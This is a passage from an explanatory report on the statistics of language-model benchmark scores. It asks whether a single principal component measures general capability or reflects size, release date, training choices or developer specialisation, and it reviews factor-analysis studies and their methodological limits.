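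Parallel analysis corrects for this by measuring what chance can do:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Make a random table with the same number of rows and columns, for instance by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any relation between benchmarks.
3. Compute and sort its eigenvalues.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the average or the 95th percentile at each position.
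5. Starting from the largest, keep real components for as long as each one beats the random value at its position.

The two rules diverge more when the table has more columns relative to its rows. For pure noise with n rows and p columns, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(p/n))². This is 1.3 for Ilić and Gignac's 591 models and 12 tests, and 3.4 for Maimon and colleagues' 60 models and 44 tasks. At the latter size, around 18 of the 44 noise components would have eigenvalues above 1.

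In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of components kept depends on the rule used. The second eigenvalue of their correlation table is about 1.03, just above the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1, so that rule would keep two components. Their parallel analysis kept only one, because random data of the same dimensions has a second eigenvalue of about 1.2.

### How the same kind of data yields one, three or eight

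Ilić found one factor using the Kaiser rule and two other criteria, but two factors using parallel analysis. Parallel analysis is normally stricter than the Kaiser rule. It probably kept more factors here because he ran it on the eigenvalues of the factor model, which leave out each test's own variance. Noise then produces eigenvalues near 0, so a very small factor can pass. The second factor raised the explained variance only from 85.4% to 87%, correlated at 0.8 with the first, and was the main factor only for TruthfulQA. Ilić dropped it, which seems right for a summary of overall capability, though it may have been weak evidence that TruthfulQA measures something else.

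Burnell and colleagues judged three or four factors plausible from a scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues used to find the point where the curve flattens. They settled on three with the Hull method, which adds factors only while each one improves the model's fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They then rotated the factors, which redistributes the explained variance so that each factor depends on a recognisable group of tasks, but leaves the total unchanged. The rotated factors were comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). None of the three looks dominant, but comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, as one would expect if all three shared a broader component.

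The three factors are also uncertain because the analysis covered 27 tasks but only 29 models. The fit index CFI was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and Ilić and Gignac treat 0.95 as the minimum. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample. Their Bayesian analysis, a method better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are compatible with a large PC-1, because of how they chose and rotated the factors. Besides applying the Kaiser rule, they required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance, so they had to add more whenever the first explained less than that. On Ilić's data, one factor would have been enough, since it explained 85.4%. They also used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each towards a few large loadings. Varimax breaks up a general factor,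 which has large loadings on all the benchmarks, and Ilić avoided such rotations for this reason.

Maimon and colleagues checked whether their eight factors were stable. When they extracted only six or seven, some of the skills merged or disappeared. When they left out a random 30% of the models, each of the eight factors reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction, but any two samples drawn this way overlap heavily. They ran a harder test on a separate leaderboard for text-embedding models, extracting six factors from each of two groups with no models in common. The first three factors agreed well, but the fifth and sixth each differed by more than 70 degrees between the groups. Some of the labels given to the eight skills are also hard to believe. For example, Pythia-Chat-7B, a small early chatbot, is one of the top two models on "graduate-level reasoning".

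They also argue that factor analysis is the better tool, because the average of their eight factor scores correlates at 0.73 with users' ratings on Chatbot Arena (where people vote between two models' answers), compared with 0.28 for an aggregate PCA score. This is weak evidence about PC-1, because the aggregate may give PC-1 the same weight as seven components that explain much less of the variation. The plain average of the task scores, which should be close to PC-1 when most tasks correlate positively, had a higher correlation with the ratings than either, at 0.86. All these correlations are based on 13 models.

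In more recent studies, parallel analysis fairly consistently points to one main component. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor, and Epoch AI found one large component, a borderline second and no others that stood out from noise. PC-1 also explains 79% of the variance in Zhu's data, although Zhu extracts three factors.

Parallel analysis can recommend keeping one component even when a single factor does not reproduce the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac note that the method gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. The single factor it recommended for their data fit poorly, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.814 against a target of 0.95, and adding a second factor raised the index only to 0.870. Much of the misfit came from pairs of similar tests. European and US history correlate at 0.97, and HellaSwag and Winogrande at 0.95, more than a shared general ability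 would explain. A link between two of the twelve tests is too small to form a component that stands out from noise, but with 591 models it is easily large enough to make a one-factor model fail.

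## Does the component measure ability, model size or release date?

The first component reflects ability, model size and release date to some extent. Larger and newer models score higher on nearly every benchmark, and that alone would produce a large first component. When researchers remove the effect of size or of release date, the correlations between benchmarks shrink but stay mostly positive. Nobody has established what causes the remaining correlations. A general ability could explain them, but so could several other things.

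### From a dominant component to a general ability

Calling PC-1 "general capability" relies on an argument with five steps:

1. One component explains most of the variance in a table of benchmark scores.
2. Other reasonable choices of models and benchmarks would give much the same result.
3. The shared variance comes from what individual models can do, and isn't a by-product of pooling small models with large ones or old models with new ones.
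4. A single property of the models produces it, not a collection of properties that happen to go together.
5. That property is an ability, so a model with more of it would also do better on tasks nobody has tested.

Most published tables support the first claim. The claim about other tables is less certain, because nobody drew the benchmarks at random from everything a model might do. Factor analysis needs tests that together cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the lack of such coverage as one reason Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić found only one. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough range of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different range.

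The models are not a random sample because, as Krakauer points out, each one is an attempt by developers who know the benchmarks to improve on its predecessors. PC-1 also captures only differences between models. If every model in a table reads English equally well, that ability adds no variance and so has no effect on PC-1, even though every score depends on it.

### How a shared trend produces a large component

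Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten unrelated skills, and developers improve all ten at the same pace. Each score then consists of a trend common to all the benchmarks, with variance V across the models in the table, and an independent part with variance 1. Any two benchmarks have a covariance of V, and each has a total variance of V + 1, so their correlation is

r = V/(V + 1)

For ten benchmarks, the formula for PC-1's share then gives the following results.

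| Trend variance V | Correlation r | PC-1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 91% |

The same arithmetic explains why a wider spread of ability raises PC-1's share of the variance. PCA uses only the scores, and a shared trend produces the same pattern in them as a shared ability. Similarly, shoe size and reading skill correlate among children aged six to sixteen because both increase with age.

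The share of variance that PC-1 explains grows with the period a table covers, even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Suppose scores on ten benchmarks each rise by 20 points a year, models come out at an even pace, and individual results scatter independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over T years, the trend has a variance of (20T)²/12, compared with 100 for the scatter. With one year of models, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.25 and PC-1 explains 33% of the variance. It explains 61% with two years of models and 86% with four.

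### Removing the effect of model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, tests whether the general factor is merely a proxy for model size. Kearns had reason to suspect this from earlier results. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and parameter count explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

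Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. Rank correlations between subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores as a function of log parameter count, and correlated the residuals, which show how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its size. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

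As a rough estimate, size accounts for nearly half of the original correlation of 0.64. This assumes that size explains the same share s of the variance in every subtask. The correlation between residuals would then be (0.64 − s)/(1 − s), which equals 0.48 when s is about 0.31. Kearns's individual curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, which is consistent with that value of s.

The remaining 0.48 may still include some effect of scale, because parameter count doesn't fully measure scale. For example, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B count as equally large, although their training compute differs greatly.

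Kearns also built what he calls the structured capabilities model. Like ordinary factor analysis, it explains the scores by a few hidden capabilities plus errors specific to each benchmark. It differs in letting each capability depend on size:

scores = L f + e, where f = w log n + u

Here f is a model's capabilities, L is how strongly each benchmark depends on them, and e is the benchmark-specific errors. The parameter count is n, w is how fast each capability grows with n, and u is the part of a capability that size does not explain. The scores are logits, corrected for guessing. Kearns used five factors throughout and compared versions with and without the logits and the size term.

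| Scores | Size term | Largest factor's share of common variance | Second factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% |
| Logits | No | 41% | 37% |
| Logits | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Kearns's results don't establish his conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size. The factor had already split in two when he switched to logits, before he added size to the model, and adding size changed the shares by only a point. Size explained 47% of the variance in the original factor, leaving more than half unexplained. The three main factors in the final model also rise with size (R² of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42), so splitting the dominant factor did not separate capability from scale. Kearns also says that his model cannot support causal claims.

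Adding size improved the statistical model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But the comparative fit index (CFI), another standard measure, got slightly worse, falling from 0.984 to 0.978.

The thesis also compares the structured model with PCA on unseen tasks. For each of the 19 subtasks in turn, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, using either the structured model or five principal components. He then related those estimates to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask and predicted the top 20%. A third method used parameter count alone. The mean squared error, in logit units, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for parameter count.

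The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as independent samples. Pairing them by subtask suits the design better and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. A single subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for 70% of the gap between the two averages. Kearns also fitted PCA to raw scores and his own model to logits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the logit transformation.

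The result for parameter count is more informative about what PC-1 measures. The principal components predicted scores on unseen subtasks with less than half the error of parameter count, so they must contain information about performance that parameter count lacks. In the case Kearns plots in detail, only PC-1 was clearly related to the held-out scores.

### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer made a similar adjustment for date, using 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. A linear trend over time explained from 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After he subtracted the trends, all ten pairwise correlations were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and PC-1's share fell from 90% to 77%. He gives the mean correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that figure appears to come from his larger set of eight benchmarks. With the nearly equal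 weights he reports, a PC-1 share of 90% implies a mean of about 0.87 for these five, so the adjustment had a larger effect than his comparison suggests. Zhu also found that adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share of common variance, from 74.5% to 59.6%.

If newer models are generally more able, adjustments like these remove some of that ability along with the trend over time. They can also leave in some of the effect of size, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in size. The adjusted figures therefore show that the positive manifold does not depend entirely on date, but they don't measure how much of it is due to ability.

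Release dates also affect how to interpret Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI included only benchmarks that share at least five models with every other benchmark, and sorted them by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. One paragraph of the write-up swaps the two medians, but the write-up's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 as the within-category figure.

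The two medians differ by only 0.11, which is some evidence that the benchmarks measure separate abilities, though not much. Kearns argues that if a mathematics benchmark correlated no better with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz, there would be little reason to say that it measures mathematical ability in particular.

Both medians could be lower among models of similar age, since Epoch AI's analysis doesn't adjust for release dates, which vary widely among the models on some benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Some individual correlations are also very uncertain. With just five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

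### Other explanations of the shared variance

Spearman's explanation was that one mental capacity contributes to every test. For language models, the common cause might be how well a model learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests another candidate, the length of text over which a system can keep its reasoning coherent, but leaves the question open.

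Krakauer describes two rival theories from psychology. One, proposed by Thomson in 1916, holds that each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose each test uses a random fraction q of a large pool of equally important processes. Two tests then share q² of the pool, and dividing this by the fraction each test uses gives a correlation of q²/q = q. A mean correlation of 0.8 therefore requires each test to use 80% of the pool. That much overlap is conceivable for benchmarks, since nearly all require a model to understand instructions, keep track of the question and answer in the right format.

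Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the other theory, mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that separate abilities help one another to develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. The abilities become correlated even though no single capacity underlies them. Something similar could happen in training if learning to program helped a model to learn mathematics, and vice versa.

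All three theories can produce the same correlations, so neither PCA nor factor analysis can distinguish between them. Doing so requires evidence beyond the benchmark scores, such as experiments that train a model on one skill and measure the effect on its other skills.

The component may also reflect training data. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give the models similar strengths. Developers also differ in how much they prepare their models for particular kinds of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that adding task-relevant data to pretraining distorts comparisons between models, even when no test questions have leaked.

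*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) evened out this preparation by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training set before testing it on that benchmark. The study covered 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. PC-1's share rose from 70% to 86%, and among Qwen models alone from 74% to 93%. Average agreement between benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (a rank correlation based on pairs of models), rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

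Unequal preparation therefore seems to make benchmarks disagree, and removing it strengthens their common dimension, which tracks pretraining compute. Ranking base models by how accurately they predicted fresh text from 2025 before any fine-tuning also gives an order close to their rankings on the individual benchmarks after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). This fits a common cause that arises in pretraining. But the largest models in the sample have 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, Pythia-70M, so differences in scale would produce a large PC-1 anyway. Fine-tuning also cannot equalise the text on which the models originally trained, and better general text could raise all the scores together.

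### "Deep" or "contingent"

The last explanation is that developers may work on everything at once, because customers want models that are good at many things. Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI) contrasts two cases that would produce much the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" case, each ability requires separate work, and the scores rise together because developers do all of that work for every release.

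Burnham finds precedents for both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models learned only to predict web text and still overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. He sees a little evidence for the contingent case in the second component of Epoch AI's data, which separates Anthropic's models from others. He sees stronger evidence in the money developers spend on training material for particular industries, though he admits they might spend it even if training on one task generalised well.

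The difference matters for forecasting because, in the contingent case, progress can remain broad only as long as developers can pay for each improvement separately.

Burnham proposes testing whether PC-1 correlates with scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not trained for. The test is hard to apply because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, and so can't tell what is unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

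Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to this test. It asks models to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI keeps secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. Epoch AI reports that models have still improved on the puzzles, and considers it unlikely that anyone trained them on this game. It also reports that models rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results are evidence against an extreme contingent view. However, improvement over time is weaker evidence than the correlation Burnham asked for, and skill at chess puzzles might carry over to a similar game but not to much else.

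Training experiments give a more direct answer, though mostly on small models. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters extra training on logic puzzles only. Its ceiling on a set of hard olympiad-style mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. The deep case predicts this kind of transfer from logic puzzles to mathematics.

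Transfer in other directions is less consistent. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test no matter which of four domains its training problems came from. But its logic scores improved mainly when it trained on logic, and its puzzle scores mainly when it trained on puzzles. If training had raised a single ability behind all four domains, the gains should have been more even. Mathematics may be a special case, because the model had probably learned a lot of it in pretraining and needed only practice in using it.

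Training a model on one skill can even make it worse at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it finds itself. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not make it better at everything.

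Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to a shift in problem-solving strategies. On a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Performance on other tasks improves or worsens depending on whether they need the strategies that training favoured or the ones it suppressed. This looks more like Thomson's overlapping processes than a rise in one ability, but the training was short, and leading developers train on many more domains at once.

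The experiments show that skills transfer between tasks, but the amount and sometimes the direction of transfer depend on the tasks and the model. The results as a whole therefore fit neither of Burnham's pure cases.

### Predicting without knowing the cause

PC-1 can be useful even while it is unclear what it measures. Psychologists still dispute what *g* is, but Krakauer notes that it predicts job performance, education and health, and that *g* scores from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. An index can predict well as long as its correlations are stable. Ilić and Gignac make a weaker claim about their general factor, describing it as achievement rather than intelligence.

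*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses correlations alone to fill in missing results in an 84 × 133 matrix of benchmark scores. Its method, BenchPress, makes no assumption about why the scores are related. Two dimensions capture most of the matrix's structure.

The reason scores rise together also matters when predicting results for unfamiliar models or tasks. If scores rise together because developers work on everything that customers want, PC-1 will overestimate performance on tasks that few customers care about. Similarly, BenchPress cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike that of any other model in the table.

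## What does a single component leave out?

Two models with the same PC-1 score can differ sharply in coding, mathematics or image understanding, because PC-1 gives only a model's overall position and leaves out its particular strengths and weaknesses. These differences matter little when one model is much stronger overall, but they can determine which of two similarly strong models is better for a given job.

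### Residuals

PC-1 implies a score for every model on every benchmark. For standardised scores, the implied score is the model's PC-1 score times the benchmark's weight. Subtracting it from the actual score gives the residual:

residual = zᵢⱼ − wⱼtᵢ

In the five-model example, CodeLlama-34B and Mistral-7B have PC-1 scores of 0.35 and 0.50, a gap of only 4% of the PC-1 range, but they differ by 20 percentage points on HumanEval, the programming benchmark. HumanEval has a weight of 0.545, so CodeLlama-34B's PC-1 score implies a standardised HumanEval score of 0.545 × 0.35 = 0.19, or 34% in the original units. CodeLlama-34B actually scored 48%, so its residual is +14 points. Mistral-7B's residual is −8 points.

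Residuals are larger than the explained variance suggests. If PC-1 explains a share v of the variance, a typical residual is √(1−v) standard deviations, so a component that explains 80% still leaves residuals of about 0.45 standard deviations. If residuals of that size are independent and normally distributed, a model half a standard deviation behind another on PC-1 will still score higher on about 24% of benchmarks. A model two standard deviations behind will score higher on fewer than 1%.

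*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) studies routers, programs that send each query to one of several models. It describes each model by a single ability score and each query by a single difficulty score. This description fits the results well for a mixture of cheap and expensive models, which differ mainly in overall capability. The paper adds that specialisation can still matter when a router chooses among leading models.

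A large residual may mean that a model is a specialist, but it may also come from a short, noisy test or an answer format that the model handles badly. Some benchmarks also follow the common direction much less closely than others. Epoch AI compared its single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the benchmarks that go into it, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. A residual is better evidence of specialisation if it recurs on similar benchmarks or in a developer's later models.

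### What the second and third components contain

The remaining components summarise the residuals. PC-2's weights must be at right angles to PC-1's, so if PC-1's weights are all positive, PC-2 must have some positive and some negative weights. PC-2 then contrasts one group of benchmarks with another, and a model can score high on it by doing well on the first group or badly on the second.

Ruan and colleagues call their second component "reasoning", because it emphasises mathematics and coding, and their third "programming". Together they explain about 17% of the variance, most of what PC-1 leaves unexplained. The table of scores has only one programming test, HumanEval, so the third component could partly reflect the quirks of that test. But when Ruan and colleagues used all three components to predict scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, the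 fitted formulas put substantial weight on HumanEval both times. The smaller components therefore seem to contain useful information about programming.

The second component differs from table to table. In Krakauer's table of five benchmarks, it explains 7% of the variance and sets GSM8K and HumanEval against GPQA Diamond and MATH, so school arithmetic and competition mathematics fall at opposite ends. In Ruan and colleagues' second component, coding and mathematics are at the same end. A label such as "reasoning" therefore describes the component from one table, and comparing it with a component of the same name elsewhere requires checking the weights.

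### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's data is high for agentic tasks and low for vision and advanced mathematics. Its seven largest weights account for over 80% of the total:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on PC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
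| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Burnham, who did the analysis, was unsure how to interpret this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this combination were all Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and both 2024 versions of Sonnet 3.5. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The combination evidently reflects the developer more than the model's overall strength.

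This component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, and estimating missing scores from similar models may have strengthened it. If those models often came from the same developer, the estimates would have made that developer's models look more alike than they are.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Epoch AI's data, supports at least part of the pattern. Ho and colleagues fitted one capability number per model and examined where its predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

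Epoch AI's later *Domain-specific ECI*, which covers newer models, keeps each benchmark's difficulty fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. That five-point gap is a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which the scale sets at 130 and 150.

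Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general indices. Comparing against the general index probably understates both differences a little, because that index includes the same mathematics and software benchmarks.

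### One index or several factors?

Residuals would matter little if they were mostly noise. Zhu tested this by checking whether several factors predict a missing benchmark score better than one overall index. The data came from a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, captured on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, but the main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

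Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or multi-step work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using tools while talking to a simulated customer). Zhu wanted to know whether they measure anything a general index misses, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before capturing the data.

The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance. Adjusting for release date lowered the share of common variance explained by the first of three factors from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had specified in advance. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the adjustment may make no difference. When the analysis included only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

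After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but that factor was not specifically economic, because it also included AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises false answers. AA-Omniscience had a loading of 0.69, higher than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50). The third factor mostly reflected one physics benchmark, CritPt, which had a loading of 0.99.

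For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu tested each formula only on models that were not used to fit it. The table gives averages over the four economic benchmarks. R² is the share of variance predicted, and RMSE (root mean squared error) is the typical error in standard deviations.

| Predictor | R² | RMSE |
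|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors plus model details | 0.800 | 0.438 |
| "First factor" alone | 0.110 | 0.950 |

The mean of the other benchmarks is the closest thing to PC-1 in the table, since the twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, and it predicts 77% of the variance. The last row is not evidence that PC-1 predicts almost nothing, because its "first factor" comes from a rotated three-factor solution, which splits the general variance among the factors. Zhu's prediction scores also omit an adjustment for the correlations between factors. As a result, the first score is roughly the part of its factor that the other two do not share, with most of the general capability removed.

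Predicting from three factors instead of the mean cut the typical error by about 9%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), though for τ²-Bench alone the interval included zero. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the mean did, so the extra information is not specific to economic work. Five factors gave a larger improvement in mean squared error (0.059) than three.

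This is consistent with the parallel analysis. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, about 8% of the total variance, which is below the cutoff of 1.57. Random data of the same shape exceed that cutoff only about one time in twenty. A component below the cutoff cannot be distinguished from noise in 96 rows, but it can still improve predictions slightly.

The improvement depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with two linear methods, which add up weighted predictors. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four economic benchmarks, and the mean squared error rose by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Trees approximate a weighted sum by splitting the data repeatedly, which is hard with 96 rows, and they were less accurate than the linear methods even when predicting from the mean. The reversal is therefore probably due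 more to trees and small samples than to the benchmarks, but it still weakens the case for several factors.

The test may also overstate how well the factors predict, because benchmarks similar to the hidden one stay in the table. For example, when Zhu hides Terminal-Bench v2.1, Terminal-Bench Hard is still among the predictors, and a formula with three inputs can give it more influence than a plain mean does. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

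Even three factors leave some large residuals. They predict GDPval scores well overall (R² of 0.88), but Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its predicted score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below its own.

### Is the common component getting weaker?

A component that explained most of the variance in 2023 may no longer do so if developers have begun to specialise. Krakauer argues that this has happened. He divided models into four periods and ran a separate PCA for each on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

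| Period | Models | Average correlation | PC-1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that, with these models, skills that used to improve together no longer do.

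Four models are far too few to show this. If four models had random scores on four unrelated benchmarks, PC-1 would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer calls the last period's result descriptive, and parallel analysis cannot be applied to it. He puts more trust in a fall in PC-1's share from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on a set of five benchmarks that adds GPQA Diamond. That comparison has seven models on each side. With so few, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

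A narrower range of ability among the models could also produce the fall, even if no skill had become more independent of the others. Shrinking the spread of a common ability to about 29% of its former size would lower the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.43. The leading models of late 2024 were all strong, and several of these benchmarks were close to saturation. When Krakauer pooled all the periods, PC-1's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%.

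He also reports that the correlations between benchmarks become mostly negative once he removes PC-1, with an average of −0.24, and infers that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But removing PC-1 would make the average negative even without such a trade-off. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five residuals must add up to almost zero, so a positive residual on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones on others. If the residuals are about equally large, their average correlation must be close to −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80, which suggests a real contrast between hard reasoning and routine problems.

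Larger samples from 2026 show no collapse. PC-1 explains 79% of the variance in Zhu's data, which include many reasoning models, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explains 75% across 156 models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.916 between 56 MMLU subjects across 4,272 models. This result is less relevant because about 98% of the models are community variants of a few open models and every subject uses the same four-option format.

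These samples mix weak and strong models, which raises the common component's share of the variance. Zhu grouped 409 configurations by their factor scores and found two groups, an older, weaker one and a newer, stronger one. In such a sample, the share can stay high even if the few best models are becoming more specialised. The large samples are therefore good evidence that PC-1 still separates weak models from strong ones, but they can't show whether it separates the leading models from one another as well as it used to.

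### Specialisation among leading developers

Comparisons of developers show that specialisation exists but changes over time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) places models on an axis from relative strength in coding (negative) to relative strength in reasoning (positive). Google's models average +5.5 and OpenAI's +3.1. Reasoning and coding scores have a correlation of 0.72 across all developers but above 0.87 within a single developer's models. This suggests that a developer's models tend to keep a similar balance between the two as they improve, and that pooling developers with different balances lowers the overall correlation.

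That balance can also shift quickly. DeepSeek's models moved from +11.2 to −4.7 in four releases, between V2.5 and V3.2. The paper attributes this to a change in pretraining, though benchmark scores alone cannot confirm the cause. A residual measured on last year's model may therefore not predict the residual of this year's model well.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) follows each developer's highest-rated model through time. Most of the developers' residuals in particular categories are noisy, but a few persist, such as Anthropic's in instruction following. Developers also cluster by profile, with OpenAI and Anthropic in a different cluster from Google and Meta. Specialisation rose and then fell, and developers caught up more in the categories where they were furthest behind the leader. This is evidence against a steady move towards specialised models.

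The differences that a single component leaves out can be large. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 80.0% to 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on whole software repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol led on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 88.8%. Both benchmarks involve programming, so even a separate coding index would hide this difference.

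### Skills that no benchmark measures

PC-1, the smaller components and the residuals are all computed from the benchmarks in the score matrix, so a skill that no benchmark measures directly has no weight of its own in any of them. It can affect PC-1 only through benchmarks that partly depend on it, and the matrix can't show how strongly they do. Adding more models doesn't help, because the missing information would have to come from a new benchmark.

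Principal component analysis can also miss a skill that a benchmark tests if nearly all models have the skill or, as the ADeLe Team points out, if nearly all lack it. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have a standard deviation of zero and the analyst cannot standardise them. The skill may appear as a new component once some models acquire it, even though the test has not changed.

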